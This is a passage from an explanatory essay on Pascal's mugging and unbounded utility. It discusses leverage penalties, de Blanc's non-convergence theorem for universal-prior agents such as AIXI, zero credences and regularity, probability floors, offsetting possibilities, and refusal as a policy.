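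The mugger can also avoid large numbers of days or people by promising Pascal, for example, one day of happiness so intense that it is worth 10^18 ordinary days. If utility has no upper limit as intensity increases, he can raise this offer as far as he likes, and the argument from leverage doesn't require the number of causal nodes to increase at the same rate. The penalty therefore protects an agent only to the extent that the agent's utility depends on the things being counted.

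### Discounting rough estimates

Another reason to distrust extravagant claims is that they tend to be poorly grounded. Holden Karnofsky develops this idea in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), a post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He observes that a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a better bet than one with three reviews averaging 5 stars. Three reviews are weak evidence, so a sensible estimate stays close to the average for all restaurants.

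Karnofsky applies the same correction to the value of actions. Suppose the agent's experience of what actions achieve gives it a normal, or bell-shaped, prior distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody then estimates that an action has value X, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is s. Bayes's rule gives a weighted average of 0 and X, in which each number's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. The adjusted value is

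X / (1 + s²).

For the mugger, Karnofsky sets s equal to X, because the claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. Above X = 1, a bigger promise makes the action less attractive. The adjusted value never exceeds 0.5, so the agent refuses every offer if the price is higher than that.

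The result depends heavily on how the error grows. In the last row of the table below, the agent applies the formula to the logarithm of the value, an extension that GiveWell suggests for quantities that vary by factors. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Spread of prior | Error in the claim | Adjusted value of a claim of X |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | Always 3 | X/10, which has no limit |
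| Standard deviation 1 | Square root of X | X/(X + 1), which stays below 1 |
| Standard deviation 1 | X | X/(X² + 1), which falls towards 0 |
| One order of magnitude | Always three orders of magnitude | Median of X^(1/10), which has no limit |

In the last case, a claim of 10^100 still has an adjusted median of 10^10. A mugger can therefore defeat the adjustment by making bigger claims, unless his possible error, measured in orders of magnitude, grows with the claim.

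The normal prior is also a strong assumption. It implies that the chance of an action's value exceeding 40 is less than 1 in 10^349. Experience of ordinary actions cannot support so small a probability, because nobody has observed more than a tiny fraction of the cases needed to check it. Priors with fatter tails, which give extreme values much more probability, fit the same experience about as well.

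Fatter tails do little harm if the prior's expected value is finite and the claim is as uninformative as Karnofsky assumes. When s equals X, an estimate of X is only about 1.6 times as likely if the true value is X as if it is 0. This may suit a noisy measurement, such as a rough calculation about a charity, but a truthful mugger reports his number exactly, while liars choose from countless numbers and may seldom pick the same one. A specific promise could then be much stronger evidence than the formula allows, and an agent with a fat-tailed prior might pay. Whether the agent pays again depends on how often liars and truthful muggers make each promise. Karnofsky is more confident in his intuition that people should discount ungrounded claims than in this formal account of it.

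Allowing for one's own errors about probability doesn't make credence fall as fast as the promise grows. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's dialogue, and in it a friend advises Pascal to allow for such errors. Pascal first tries a simple model in which half of all muggers deserve a credence of 1 in 10^16 and the other half 1 in 10^20, but he can't tell them apart and has to guess. His guess carries no information, so the right credence is the average, about 1 in 2 × 10^16. If he guesses the higher figure, he should halve the offer's expected value. He would then reject a mugger who offers 1.5 expected Utils for each Util in the wallet, but not one who offers 100.

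If Pascal guesses the lower figure, the correction favors paying the mugger. The mugger compensates for the low credence with a reward of 1.5 × 10^20 happy days, which at the average credence is worth about 7,500 Utils. Pascal should therefore plan to pay the mugger who seems less trustworthy. Russell also considers errors that vary by several orders of magnitude. The correction can then be much larger, but it is always finite. It depends on the credence Pascal reports and not on the reward, so the mugger can overcome it by offering more.

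### The argument from hypothetical updates

All these proposals face a general argument about what the agent would believe if it saw better evidence. Suppose the mugger has made promise n, and let E be some spectacular display such as the portal in the sky. One way for the promise to be genuine is for it to be genuine and for E to occur. The agent's present credence must therefore satisfy

p(n) ≥ (chance of E) × (credence in the promise after seeing E).

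The chance of E is tiny, but it has a minimum that does not depend on n, because a hallucination could produce the same experience whatever number the mugger names. If seeing the display would make the agent at least 50% confident that the promise is genuine, however large n is, then p(n) is always at least half of that minimum. With unbounded utility, some promise is then large enough to make the agent pay now, before seeing the display.

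*Pascal's Muggle* contains a version of this argument, which its mugger calls "the method of imaginary updates". Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience could not favour one hypothesis over another by more than 10^(10^26) to 1, a very generous limit. If some possible experience would bring the agent to even odds on the mugger's promise, the agent's present credence in it must be at least about 1 in 10^(10^26). A promise of 3↑↑5 lives is easily large enough to outweigh a credence that small.

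The argument works even if the agent doesn't reach even odds. Suppose the mugger takes it on a tour of other dimensions for several days, and everything happens as he predicted. One rival explanation is that the agent is a Boltzmann brain, a brain that particles have formed by chance, with false memories of the tour. If the agent would then find the mugger's story more likely than this explanation, its present credence in the story must be higher than the chance that such a brain exists and has those memories. That chance might be around 1 in e^(10^66), but 3↑↑5 lives are enough to outweigh odds that small too.

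Any agent with unbounded utility that is immune to the mugger's offers must therefore keep doubting large enough promises after any given display of evidence, however overwhelming. This holds whether or not the agent uses Hanson's penalty.

Yudkowsky replies that he would change his mind if he really saw the sky open, but that imagining it gives him no reason to change it now. A person with limited reasoning ability can discover that their original probabilities were mistaken. If something they thought had a 1 in 10^100 chance seems to be happening, they should reconsider how they arrived at that figure instead of mechanically updating it. He accepts that this makes him logically incoherent, and thinks that is excusable in a finite mind. His reply may well describe how sensible people behave, but it does not help an agent that maximises expected utility with coherent probabilities. If such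 an agent expects that some possible experience would make a promise believable, its credence in the promise must already be high enough to allow for that possibility.

A coherent agent can instead accept the consequence. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger is to be extremely confident that he is lying or mistaken. It concedes that falling credences would still allow some long-shot gambles. This confidence is easier to defend in the portal case than it first appears. The display is good evidence that the mugger has strange powers, but it hardly helps distinguish someone who can save a million lives from someone who can save 3↑↑5. The physics example is harder because the data support particular equations, which imply an enormous number of future lives.

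### Beliefs fitted to values

An agent could guarantee its immunity by giving each promise a credence below c/U(n). But what the agent wants would then affect what it believes about the world. Two physicists with the same data could disagree about dark energy because only one of them cared about the number of future people. In the discussion of his 2007 post, Yudkowsky gave the example of physicists who had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They could not dismiss the possibility on the grounds that it would kill so many people, because the harm an event would do does not make it less likely.

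The leverage penalty largely avoids this objection because it depends on how many people or causal nodes an agent could control, not on how much the agent cares about them. But for the same reason, it doesn't protect against the single day of intense happiness. If a penalty doesn't depend on utility, the mugger may find a promise whose utility grows faster than its probability falls, but a penalty that does needs some justification other than the wish to avoid paying him.

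A simple construction shows how far a penalty that ignores utility can go. Take any list of credences p(n), all greater than zero, and suppose an agent's utility for promise n is n/p(n). Each promise then has an expected utility of n, so the mugger can always win by naming a larger one. If credences depend only on evidence, no choice of positive credences can protect every unbounded utility function. (Peter de Blanc has proved a related result about agents that give some probability to every computable hypothesis.)

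Conversely, if the credences fall towards zero at any rate, however slow, some unbounded utility function rises slowly enough to be safe. For example, if an agent's utility for promise n is 1 divided by the square root of p(n), the promise's expected utility is the square root of p(n), which shrinks towards zero. The agent can then scale these utilities down by a constant factor to keep the expected utility below any given price from the first promise onwards.

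Whether an agent is immune to the mugger's offers therefore depends on how its beliefs happen to match its values. If it values lives in proportion to their number, it is immune only if its credence in the promise falls at least as fast as the number of lives promised rises, on every theory it takes seriously. Hanson's argument comes closest to justifying this, but it relies on disputed reasoning about where in the world an observer should expect to be. An agent that is 99.9% sure of the argument still has a 0.1% credence that no such penalty applies. If its credence in the promise would fall too slowly without the penalty, the mugger only has to promise about a thousand times as much, or somewhat more, to get the wallet.

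## Must every possibility be given some probability?

An agent with unbounded utility can refuse every offer if its credence in the promises falls fast enough as they grow. But it must then strongly doubt some claims that take only a few words to state. This conflicts with the natural idea that an open-minded agent should give some probability to everything that could be true, and more to simpler hypotheses. Taken literally, that idea leaves an agent with unbounded utility in a worse position than any mugger could. At the other extreme, an agent that gives outlandish promises no credence at all defeats the mugger, but could never learn that he was honest.

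### A prior that covers every program

Solomonoff induction, the rule Yudkowsky had in mind when he devised the mugging, makes this open-mindedness precise. It starts by giving a nonzero probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, however strange. These starting probabilities are called the universal prior, and each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis roughly halves its probability.

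The best-known agent that uses this prior is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI begins without knowing how its environment works or what will earn it a reward. It maximises its expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments and weighted by the universal prior. No other agent does better on that average, though some do better in particular environments. The standard version of AIXI draws each reward from a finite set and gives later rewards less and less weight, so the total has an upper limit. Without such a limit, the averages may not converge.

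### De Blanc's theorem

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, showed how this happens. In his model, the agent acts by sending a whole number to its environment, and it perceives the whole number that the environment returns. The agent has already tried a finite set of inputs, and it gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits the results so far. Its utility depends only on the number returned.

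The theorem has two further conditions. First, there must be a computable function that takes any program expressing a hypothesis and returns a positive lower limit on that hypothesis's probability. The universal prior meets this condition, because a hypothesis with a program of L bits has a probability of at least roughly 1/2^L, which is easy to compute from the program's length. Second, the absolute value of the agent's utility must never fall below some unbounded computable function. Any computable unbounded utility function meets this condition. De Blanc proved that the expected utility of every untried input is then undefined, because the sum that defines it does not converge.

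The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Let B(n) be the largest number that any program of at most n bits prints before it halts. There are only finitely many such programs, so B(n) is always finite, but it eventually outgrows every function that a computer could calculate. To see why, take any computable function f. A program that prints f(n) + 1 needs a recipe for f, which has a fixed length, and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. For every large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits, so B(n) is at least f(n) + 1. (De Blanc orders programs by their place in a list instead of their length, but the idea is the same.)

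Let X be a program of at most n bits that prints B(n). Consider the hypothesis that the environment will return the same results as before for inputs already tried, but will answer any other input with an outcome whose utility is at least the number X prints. Describing this hypothesis takes X plus a fixed number of extra bits, k, so its probability is at least about 1/2^(n + k). Its utility is at least B(n). Since B(n) eventually exceeds 2^(n + k), the hypothesis for every large enough n adds at least 1 to the expected utility. There are infinitely many such hypotheses, so the sum cannot converge. If the extreme outcomes are bad instead of good, each of these terms is −1 or lower, and the sum still cannot converge.

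A harsher penalty for complexity would not help. If probabilities fell as 1/(3↑↑n) instead of 1/2^n, B(n) would still outgrow 3↑↑n, because a computer can in principle calculate 3↑↑n.

Bostrom's Pascal can calculate that paying is worth more than refusing, but de Blanc's agent cannot calculate the expected utility of either. The agent has this problem even without a mugger, because any untried action has some tiny chance of producing an outcome worth B(n), and so does every alternative to it. Maximising expected utility then gives the agent no reason to pay, to refuse, or to do anything else.

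In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and perceives repeatedly and compares whole policies. If the agent's utility is unbounded only above, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or infinite. If it is unbounded in both directions, every expected utility is undefined. Gathering evidence does not solve the problem, because the hypotheses in the proof agree with everything the agent has observed and Bayes's rule therefore never lowers their probability.

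### What the theorem leaves open

The trouble comes from combining unbounded utility with a particular kind of prior. LessWrong's wiki entry on Pascal's mugging warns that people sometimes misread the theorem as showing that any agent with unbounded utility is inconsistent. The agent whose credence in promise n was 1/4^n, and whose utility for it was 2^n, avoids the problem because its expected utilities add up to a finite total. The theorem doesn't apply to it because its credence depends on the size of the promise. Although 3↑↑↑↑3 has a very short description, this agent's credence in the promise with that number is far lower than simplicity alone would justify.

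Hanson's leverage penalty works in a similar way. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of lives saved, and the agent divides the simplicity-based probability of each hypothesis by that number. Each hypothesis then contributes only its original probability to the expected utility, and those probabilities add up to no more than 1. The theorem doesn't apply, because no computable function can set a positive lower limit on the reduced probabilities. Computing such a limit would require knowing how large a number each program will print, which no general procedure can determine.

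De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid the conclusion, and thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest. Another is to drop the assumption that utility depends on what the agent perceives, which he calls perhaps the most philosophically questionable in the paper. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends, but not about the family and friends themselves. The theorem doesn't apply without this assumption, but the agent may still face a similar problem. If a short program can describe a world in which some action saves B(n) lives, and the agent gives that world a probability based on the program's length, much the same argument seems to apply to an agent that cares about real lives.

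The agent could also have a utility function that no computer can calculate. For instance, let the utility of a number of happy days be the smallest n for which B(n) is at least that number. This function has no upper limit, but it rises so slowly that it behaves much like a bounded one for any promise a mugger could write down. The utility of 3↑↑↑↑3 days is at most the length of a program that prints the number, perhaps a few hundred bits, so a one-in-a-million chance of that many days would be worth less than a thousandth of a unit.

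*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) allows AIXI to have many more utility functions, but not unbounded ones. Its agent assigns a utility to the entire history of its actions and perceptions, instead of adding up rewards. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the agent has an optimal policy if its utility function is continuous, which roughly means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. In their example, an agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never does. Whenever it plans to press the button, it would earn more by waiting one more step, so no policy is optimal.

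Continuity also rules out unbounded utility in their model. Each step allows only finitely many actions and perceptions. So if utility were unbounded, it would be unbounded among the histories that begin with some particular first step, then among those that continue with some particular second step, and so on. Together, these steps form an infinite history with a finite utility. But other histories could match it for any chosen number of steps and still have arbitrarily high utility, which continuity forbids. De Blanc's problem therefore remains for unbounded utility.

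His last suggestion is to consider fewer hypotheses, such as only those programs of n bits that halt within 2^n steps. These can print at most 2^n digits, so a steep enough computable penalty would make probability fall faster than utility rises. But the agent would then avoid the problem by being closed-minded about short programs that take a long time to run. It would give zero probability to every short program that prints 3↑↑↑↑3 in full, since none could finish in time.

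### Giving the promise no credence

If Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise is exactly zero, the promise adds nothing to the expected utility of handing over his wallet, because zero multiplied by any finite utility is zero. He can therefore refuse the mugger and keep his unbounded utility function. Critics call this the dogmatic solution, because he must keep disbelieving the promise whatever happens next.

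The reason lies in the standard rule for updating on evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the new credence is

p(H given E) = p(H and E) / p(E),

as long as p(E) is above zero. "H and E" cannot be more probable than H alone. If p(H) is zero, the top of the fraction is zero, and so is the result. The mugger could open the sky and take Pascal on a week's tour of other dimensions without raising his credence at all. The leverage penalty could require more than a googol bits of evidence to overcome, but no finite amount can overcome a zero.

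This rule does not cover evidence that itself had a credence of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes alternative theories that define conditional credences in such cases, and these might let Pascal raise a credence from zero. But they do not help with the mugger's displays. A hallucination could produce the same experiences, so Pascal's credence in having them is positive and the ordinary formula applies.

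Many philosophers think that rational agents should avoid such zeros. Under the principle of regularity, any credence an agent has in a logically consistent proposition must be greater than zero. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, quotes David Lewis's reason: an agent that starts with zeros and updates in the standard way "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". John Kemeny and Abner Shimony also argued in 1955 that an agent that violates regularity will accept some set of bets on which it could lose but cannot gain. The encyclopedia questions whether this is a serious fault, since the agent may never lose anything.

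It looks more serious if the possible losses have no limit. Suppose a bookmaker offers Pascal a penny now, and in return Pascal must endure a million years of misery if the mugger turns out to be genuine. If Pascal's credence in that is zero, he won't give the mugger a penny, but he should accept the bookmaker's offer, because the penny is free money. He should accept however long the misery would last, even if it would fall on everyone he loves.

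Giving zero credence to one mugger's story would not be enough either. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, point out that any passer-by might secretly have the powers that Bostrom's mugger claims. If Pascal gives this some credence, he may have reason to walk up to strangers and offer them his wallet. To avoid this, he would have to give zero credence to every such story, including ones nobody has told him. In de Blanc's model, ruling out any finite number of hypotheses leaves infinitely many that each add at least 1 to the sum.

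### Are zeros ever reasonable?

It is hard to avoid giving some possibilities a probability of zero. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a radium atom that could decay at any moment. The probability that it decays at exactly noon is zero, although it might. The encyclopedia's example is a coin of unknown bias, where every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability that the coin is exactly fair is then zero. Some defenders of regularity replace these zeros with infinitesimals, positive quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number. Others accept the zeros and say that an agent can give something zero credence without considering it impossible.

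These examples don't justify giving the mugger's promise zero probability. They arise because infinitely many points share the probability evenly, and no positive number is small enough to give to each. The mugger's possible promises can be listed, so an agent can give each one some credence by assigning 1/2 to the first, 1/4 to the second, and so on. Hájek and Jackson add that a zero may be dogmatic even if it doesn't express certainty, because the evidence may not support it.

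Pruss (2021), in *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity*, separates the case for regularity into two arguments. The technical one is that it is hard to make sense of updating on something with a probability of zero. Pruss replies that this gives no reason to avoid assigning zero to events on which the agent would never update. Pascal might update on a strange light in the sky or a week of strange experiences, but not on the bare fact that the mugger can grant any reward, so the technical argument does not prevent him from giving that claim a probability of zero, though Lewis's complaint about stubbornness still applies.

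Greco argues that regularity is a poor ideal for human beings. Exact Bayesian reasoning quickly becomes unmanageable as hypotheses multiply, and regularity requires a vast number of them. Greco suggests that a limited agent should first build a small model of its situation and then assign probabilities only within that model. He borrows a parable from Daniel Dennett in which a robot must rescue its battery from a room with a time bomb. The robot sits outside listing the implications it has decided to ignore, and the bomb goes off. People have to leave most possibilities out of their reasoning, and Greco thinks an agent shows open-mindedness through the possibilities it chooses to include.

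This explains why nobody needs to estimate the chance that each passer-by is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension. It helps less once the mugger has described that possibility and asked for the wallet. Pascal could still leave the possibility out of his model, but he needs a reason. If his reason is that the promised reward is too large, he is again letting the stakes determine what he takes seriously.

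The strongest defence of dogmatism is an analogy with Occam's razor. Suppose an agent treats every sequence of 100 coin flips as equally likely. After 99 heads in a row, it still gives heads a probability of one half on the last flip, because the two remaining sequences started out equally likely. To learn anything from experience, it must start out treating some patterns as more likely than others. Evidence alone cannot justify that starting point, but people accept it because they could not reason without it. Perhaps they are also justified in giving outlandish promises zero credence, because they could not make sensible decisions otherwise.

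The comparison is weaker than it looks, because preferring simple hypotheses helps an agent learn from evidence, while giving a hypothesis zero probability prevents the agent from learning that it is true. Usefulness for learning also isn't enough to single out one prior. An agent that preferred simple hypotheses but gave extra probability to one absurd hypothesis could learn about everything else just as well.

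A milder dogmatist could assign probability zero only to the claim that the mugger will keep any promise, however large, and give every particular promise some credence. This zero is much easier to defend. Somebody who woke up in what seemed to be heaven could come to believe, as the millennia passed, that it would last another trillion years. They could never become convinced that it would last forever, but this would hardly affect their plans for any finite period. But the milder zero alone does not defeat the mugger, because he can always make a finite promise, and the agent's credence in that promise must still be low enough to make paying not worthwhile.

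### Probability floors

A probability floor might seem less arbitrary than a list of forbidden stories, but people use the term for two opposite policies. One sets any credence below the floor to zero, and the other allows no credence to fall below the floor.

Suppose an agent sets every credence below one in a million to zero, and someone flips a fair coin 20 times. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences of heads and tails, each with a probability slightly below one in a million. The agent therefore gives every sequence a credence of zero, although it knows that one of them must occur. It cannot fix this by scaling up the other credences, because no sequence has a nonzero credence. A lower threshold leads to the same problem with more flips. For a threshold of one in 10^30, 100 flips are enough.

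The agent's beliefs also depend on how it describes the outcomes. "All heads" and "all tails" each fall below the floor, but "all heads or all tails" has a probability of about 1.9 in a million, which is above it. The agent therefore gives each outcome zero probability but gives some probability to one or the other happening.

An agent could avoid this incoherence by dividing the possibilities in one fixed way, deleting the unlikely ones and rescaling the rest. Its beliefs would then depend on how finely it divided them. Suppose it gives the mugger a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an Operator. If "he is an Operator" is one item on its list, the agent keeps that possibility. If the list has a separate item for each of 20 equally likely dimensions an Operator could come from, each item has a 1 in 2 million chance, and the agent deletes them all.

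Even a sensible list can lead the agent astray if it applies the floor after each piece of evidence. Take a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at first. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each tail halves them. If the first 20 flips are all tails, the credence in that hypothesis drops just below one in a million and becomes zero. If the next 40 are all heads, an ordinary Bayesian will be almost certain that it is true, but this agent's credence will still be zero. Such runs are rare, but no further evidence can correct the mistake. (A rule that keeps the credence and ignores it only in choice avoids these problems of belief, though it has difficulties of its own.)

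This kind of floor does not stop the mugger either, because he can choose a promise to which the agent gives a credence just above the floor. The table shows an agent whose utility is proportional to happy days, and whose credence in a promise of X days is 1/√X. The wallet is worth 1 Util, and the floor is one in a million.

| Days promised | Original credence | Expected Utils if lower credences become zero | Expected Utils if no credence may be lower |
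|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10^10 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^14 | 1 in 10 million | 0 | 100 million |
| 10^20 | 1 in 10 billion | 0 | 100 trillion |

If credences below the floor become zero, the agent refuses an offer of 10^14 days but pays for 10^10, so the mugger can succeed by promising less. Raising the floor would rule out more promises, but any remaining promise of more than one day would still have a higher expected utility than the wallet. The floor protects an agent only if its credences already give every remaining promise a lower expected utility than the wallet.

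The second policy, under which no credence may fall below one in a million, also fails in the coin case. If each of the 1,048,576 sequences had a credence of at least one in a million, their probabilities would add up to more than 1. The policy also requires much more than admitting that we are fallible. Greco quotes an argument by the philosopher David Christensen that someone who has never made a mistake in balancing a chequebook still should not be certain of avoiding one. This argument supports a positive credence in error, but not a minimum credence for every possibility.

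A probability floor also makes the mugger's work easier, because if he knows the floor, he doesn't need to find out what his victim believes. If the price is c and the floor is f, he needs only to promise a reward with a utility greater than c/f. For a wallet worth 1 Util and a floor of one in a million, just over a million happy days is enough. Hájek and Jackson make a similar point about Pascal's wager. Only finitely many people will ever consider it, so there is a smallest positive credence in God among them, and a large enough finite reward would persuade them all.

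A universal minimum credence can even make an immune agent vulnerable. The agent that assigns promise n a credence of 1/4^n and a utility of 2^n could refuse every offer. If its credences may not fall below one in a million, promise 20 has an expected utility of about 1.05 Utils, so the agent hands over the wallet.

A more limited minimum would be coherent. Because the mugger makes one promise at a time, the agent could adopt a policy of giving whichever promise he makes a credence of at least one in a million. These credences apply in different situations, so they do not have to add up to 1 or less. But the mugger can still exploit this policy by naming a large enough reward.

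Regularity does not require such a minimum. An agent can give every promise a positive credence while letting those credences get arbitrarily close to zero, as the 1/4^n agent did before it adopted the floor.

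## Can expected utility itself supply a reason to refuse?

An agent who maximizes expected utility compares paying the mugger with refusing, so the possible results of refusing matter. Keeping the wallet could also lead to a vast reward, the money could do more good elsewhere, and a habit of refusing could discourage muggers. The agent could refuse for any of these reasons without changing its utility function or decision rule.

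### Opposite possibilities

An old objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and some might reward disbelief. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, adapt this objection to the mugging. In their version of the dialogue, a stranger interrupts as Pascal reaches for his wallet. The stranger asks the mugger to imagine that one of the mugger's associates gives Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing. This is absurdly unlikely, but so is the mugger's promise, and Pascal decides that neither is likelier than the other. On this account, the mugger's trick is to draw attention to one remote possibility and away from those that balance it.

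The balance has to be very close. Let p be Pascal's credence that paying will bring the reward, and q his credence that refusing will. He should pay when

(p − q) × U > c.

In Bostrom's dialogue, p is 10^-16, U is 10^18 Utils and c is 1 Util. If q is half of p, paying still brings an expected 50 Utils. Pascal should keep his wallet only if q is at least 99% of p, and the larger the promise, the closer q must be to p. The table holds p fixed as the promise grows.

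| Happy days promised | Expected Utils from paying if q is 0 | How far q can fall below p |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 100 | 1% |
| 10^20 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 10^26 | 10 billion | 1 part in 10 billion |

Ordinary consequences don't need to cancel so exactly. Helping an old man across the street might disturb the air and cause a hurricane decades later, but so might leaving him on the kerb. If the two probabilities differ by a trillionth of a trillionth, the difference hardly matters, because the damage a hurricane can do is limited. But when the prize can grow without limit, any fixed difference in probability that favours paying will matter once the prize is large enough.

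Before the mugger speaks, an exact balance is fairly plausible. Pascal has no more reason to think that strangers secretly reward people for giving away their wallets than for keeping them, so he need not give his wallet to passers-by. But once the mugger says which choice he will reward, the balance survives only if his statement is no evidence of what he will do. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a 10^-16 chance that the mugger has magical powers and will reward one choice or the other. If such beings keep their word 51% of the time and do the opposite 49% of the time, paying raises the chance of a reward by 2 × 10^-18. When the reward is 10^18 days, that increase is worth 2 Utils, or twice the value of the wallet.

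Hiller and Hasan reply that a being with such powers would be unlikely to want a wallet, so the request is evidence of fraud. This is a good reason to lower p, but it also lowers the chance that this mugger will reward a refusal, so it shrinks the difference between p and q without removing it. Pascal might instead suspect that powerful beings prefer people who resist frauds, which would make q greater than p. He should then refuse every such offer, but he might also have reason to seek out muggers in order to refuse them.

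The stranger concedes that if the two sides don't balance, "maybe he should take your offer". He insists only that Pascal has no reason to favour either side, which is weaker than having a reason to think the two sides are exactly equal. If Pascal's credences were equal, very slight evidence would tip them, such as the mugger correctly guessing how many coins are in the wallet.

This defence doesn't require Pascal to ignore small probabilities in general. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal still counts the slight chance that a drive will worsen climate change, because the drive is more likely to do harm than good. He also backs away from the mugger, who might knock him out at any of countless instants. An attack at any given instant is very improbable, but moving away makes each one a little less likely, and he has no offsetting reason to stay.

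If the possibilities balance for every promise, Pascal is immune to offers but not to gambles. In a lottery with stated odds, he cannot win the prize if he keeps his stake, so nothing cancels the chance of winning that a ticket gives him.

### Balfour's two shops

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* tests the idea of cancelling with a case that involves no magic. In a pub, the mugger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a deadly plague. He says that the brewery that makes the local ale also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one-in-a-million chance that buying the mugger a pint would stop it. Ten quadrillion people might live in the future, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

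Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway. The mugger accepts this and divides the benefit by 100, which leaves a tenth of a life for £2. He mistakenly gives this as 200 days (it is 2,000 at his figure of 20,000 days to a life), and Pascal buys the pint.

The mugger then warns Pascal that the future of humanity will mug him for the rest of his life. He gives the example of choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one passes a diplomatic building, where Pascal might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop's bright orange packaging might make some future leader irritable, while the first shop's packaging is a calming blue. He suggests treating the two risks as equal. The mugger agrees that both stories are possible but sees no reason why the risks should be exactly equal.

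With ten quadrillion lives at stake, a difference in extinction risk of only 5 in 10^21 is worth a day of somebody's life. Nobody can compare the extinction risks of two shopping trips that precisely. An agent might reasonably estimate the difference as zero, but it is unlikely to do so for every pair of actions. When the estimate is not zero, the future of humanity will usually outweigh everything else. Balfour's mugger adds that Pascal might even have to commit murder.

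This sequel makes the problem harder in two ways. The size of the future comes from published estimates, so Pascal can't dismiss it as a number the mugger made up. And humanity already has some chance of surviving, which each choice raises or lowers very slightly, so Pascal needs immunity to shifts. Hiller and Hasan respond that at least some of these risks are symmetrical, but they accept that their defence works only for those risks.

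### Better uses for the money

If a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of a vast reward is worth 10 livres, Pascal should ask where 10 livres will buy the best chance of such a reward. The mugger needs him to believe that such rewards might be possible and that paying the mugger is the best way to get one. Pascal can't rule out the first claim, but ordinary experience of muggers gives him good reason to doubt the second. If people can live for quadrillions of days, medical research may be a likelier way to achieve that than paying the mugger.

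Suppose a research project offers a 10^-15 chance of 10^18 happy days in return for the 10 livres. Its expected utility is 1,000 Utils, against 100 for the mugger's offer, so Pascal refuses the mugger and funds the project. In effect, he has learned that his wallet is worth 1,000 Utils instead of 1. But if his credence in the mugger stays at 10^-16, the mugger only has to promise more than 10^19 days to make paying him the better option. With that credence fixed, the mugger can outbid any alternative with a finite expected utility by promising a large enough finite number of days.

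The argument works better if Pascal's credence also falls as the promise grows. Under Hanson's leverage penalty, for example, giving a mugger five dollars might save one expected life no matter how many lives he promises to save. An agent that knew another way to save two expected lives for five dollars would then refuse all his offers, but only while that better project still needed money.

Pascal could also keep his wallet in case a more credible mugger comes along. But when one does, an even more credible one might follow. Pascal must either wait forever and never get a reward or eventually give his wallet to a mugger.

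The mugger can also ask for something that has no better use. If he wants Pascal to endure an hour of toothache, Pascal can't put the toothache toward another cause, as he could with money. Even when a better use exists, the better-uses argument doesn't make Pascal less reckless. It implies that he should chase tiny chances of enormous rewards more efficiently, and anyone who thinks it absurd to pay the mugger may find it nearly as absurd to spend the 10 livres on a search for the Seventh Dimension.

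### Refusal as a policy

Bostrom's Pascal might have done better not to tell the mugger how likely he thought the mugger was to be honest. In one of the games in Baumann's *Counting on numbers*, the first player names a number n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. The second player therefore wins by naming the larger number. Pascal is in the first player's position once he has put the probability of the mugger's honesty at 1/n, because the mugger can then name a reward large enough to outweigh it.

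But keeping quiet doesn't protect Pascal, because he has some credence in each promise whether or not he announces it, and the mugger can assume that credence is low and promise a great deal. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal also tries silence, but he gives it up because he can't say why he should refuse to estimate this probability and not others. Pascal is protected if his credence falls fast enough as the promise grows, but this makes him immune only to offers.

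Zvi Mowshowitz defends a more ambitious policy, never paying for unsupported promises, in the blog post *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence*. He observes that robbers carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint, and that they would use bananas if people also paid robbers who pointed bananas at them. Similarly, an agent that pays anyone who recites a large enough number gives people a reason to recite large numbers. Mowshowitz thinks an agent should choose a general policy for responding, taking into account how that policy affects who approaches it, instead of judging each request separately. He would still pay the mugger who opens the sky, because someone who can do that has no need to lie for five dollars.

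The risk of attracting liars doesn't outweigh an unbounded prize from an honest mugger. Suppose that a reputation for paying attracts so many liars that Pascal loses everything he has, including his remaining 20,000 happy days. If there is a 10^-16 chance that one of the muggers is genuine, paying them all is still worthwhile if the genuine one would deliver more than 2 × 10^20 days. A commenter on the post makes much the same objection, that Pascal's possible losses to liars are finite while the reward has no limit. A reputation for refusing would also deter any genuine benefactor.

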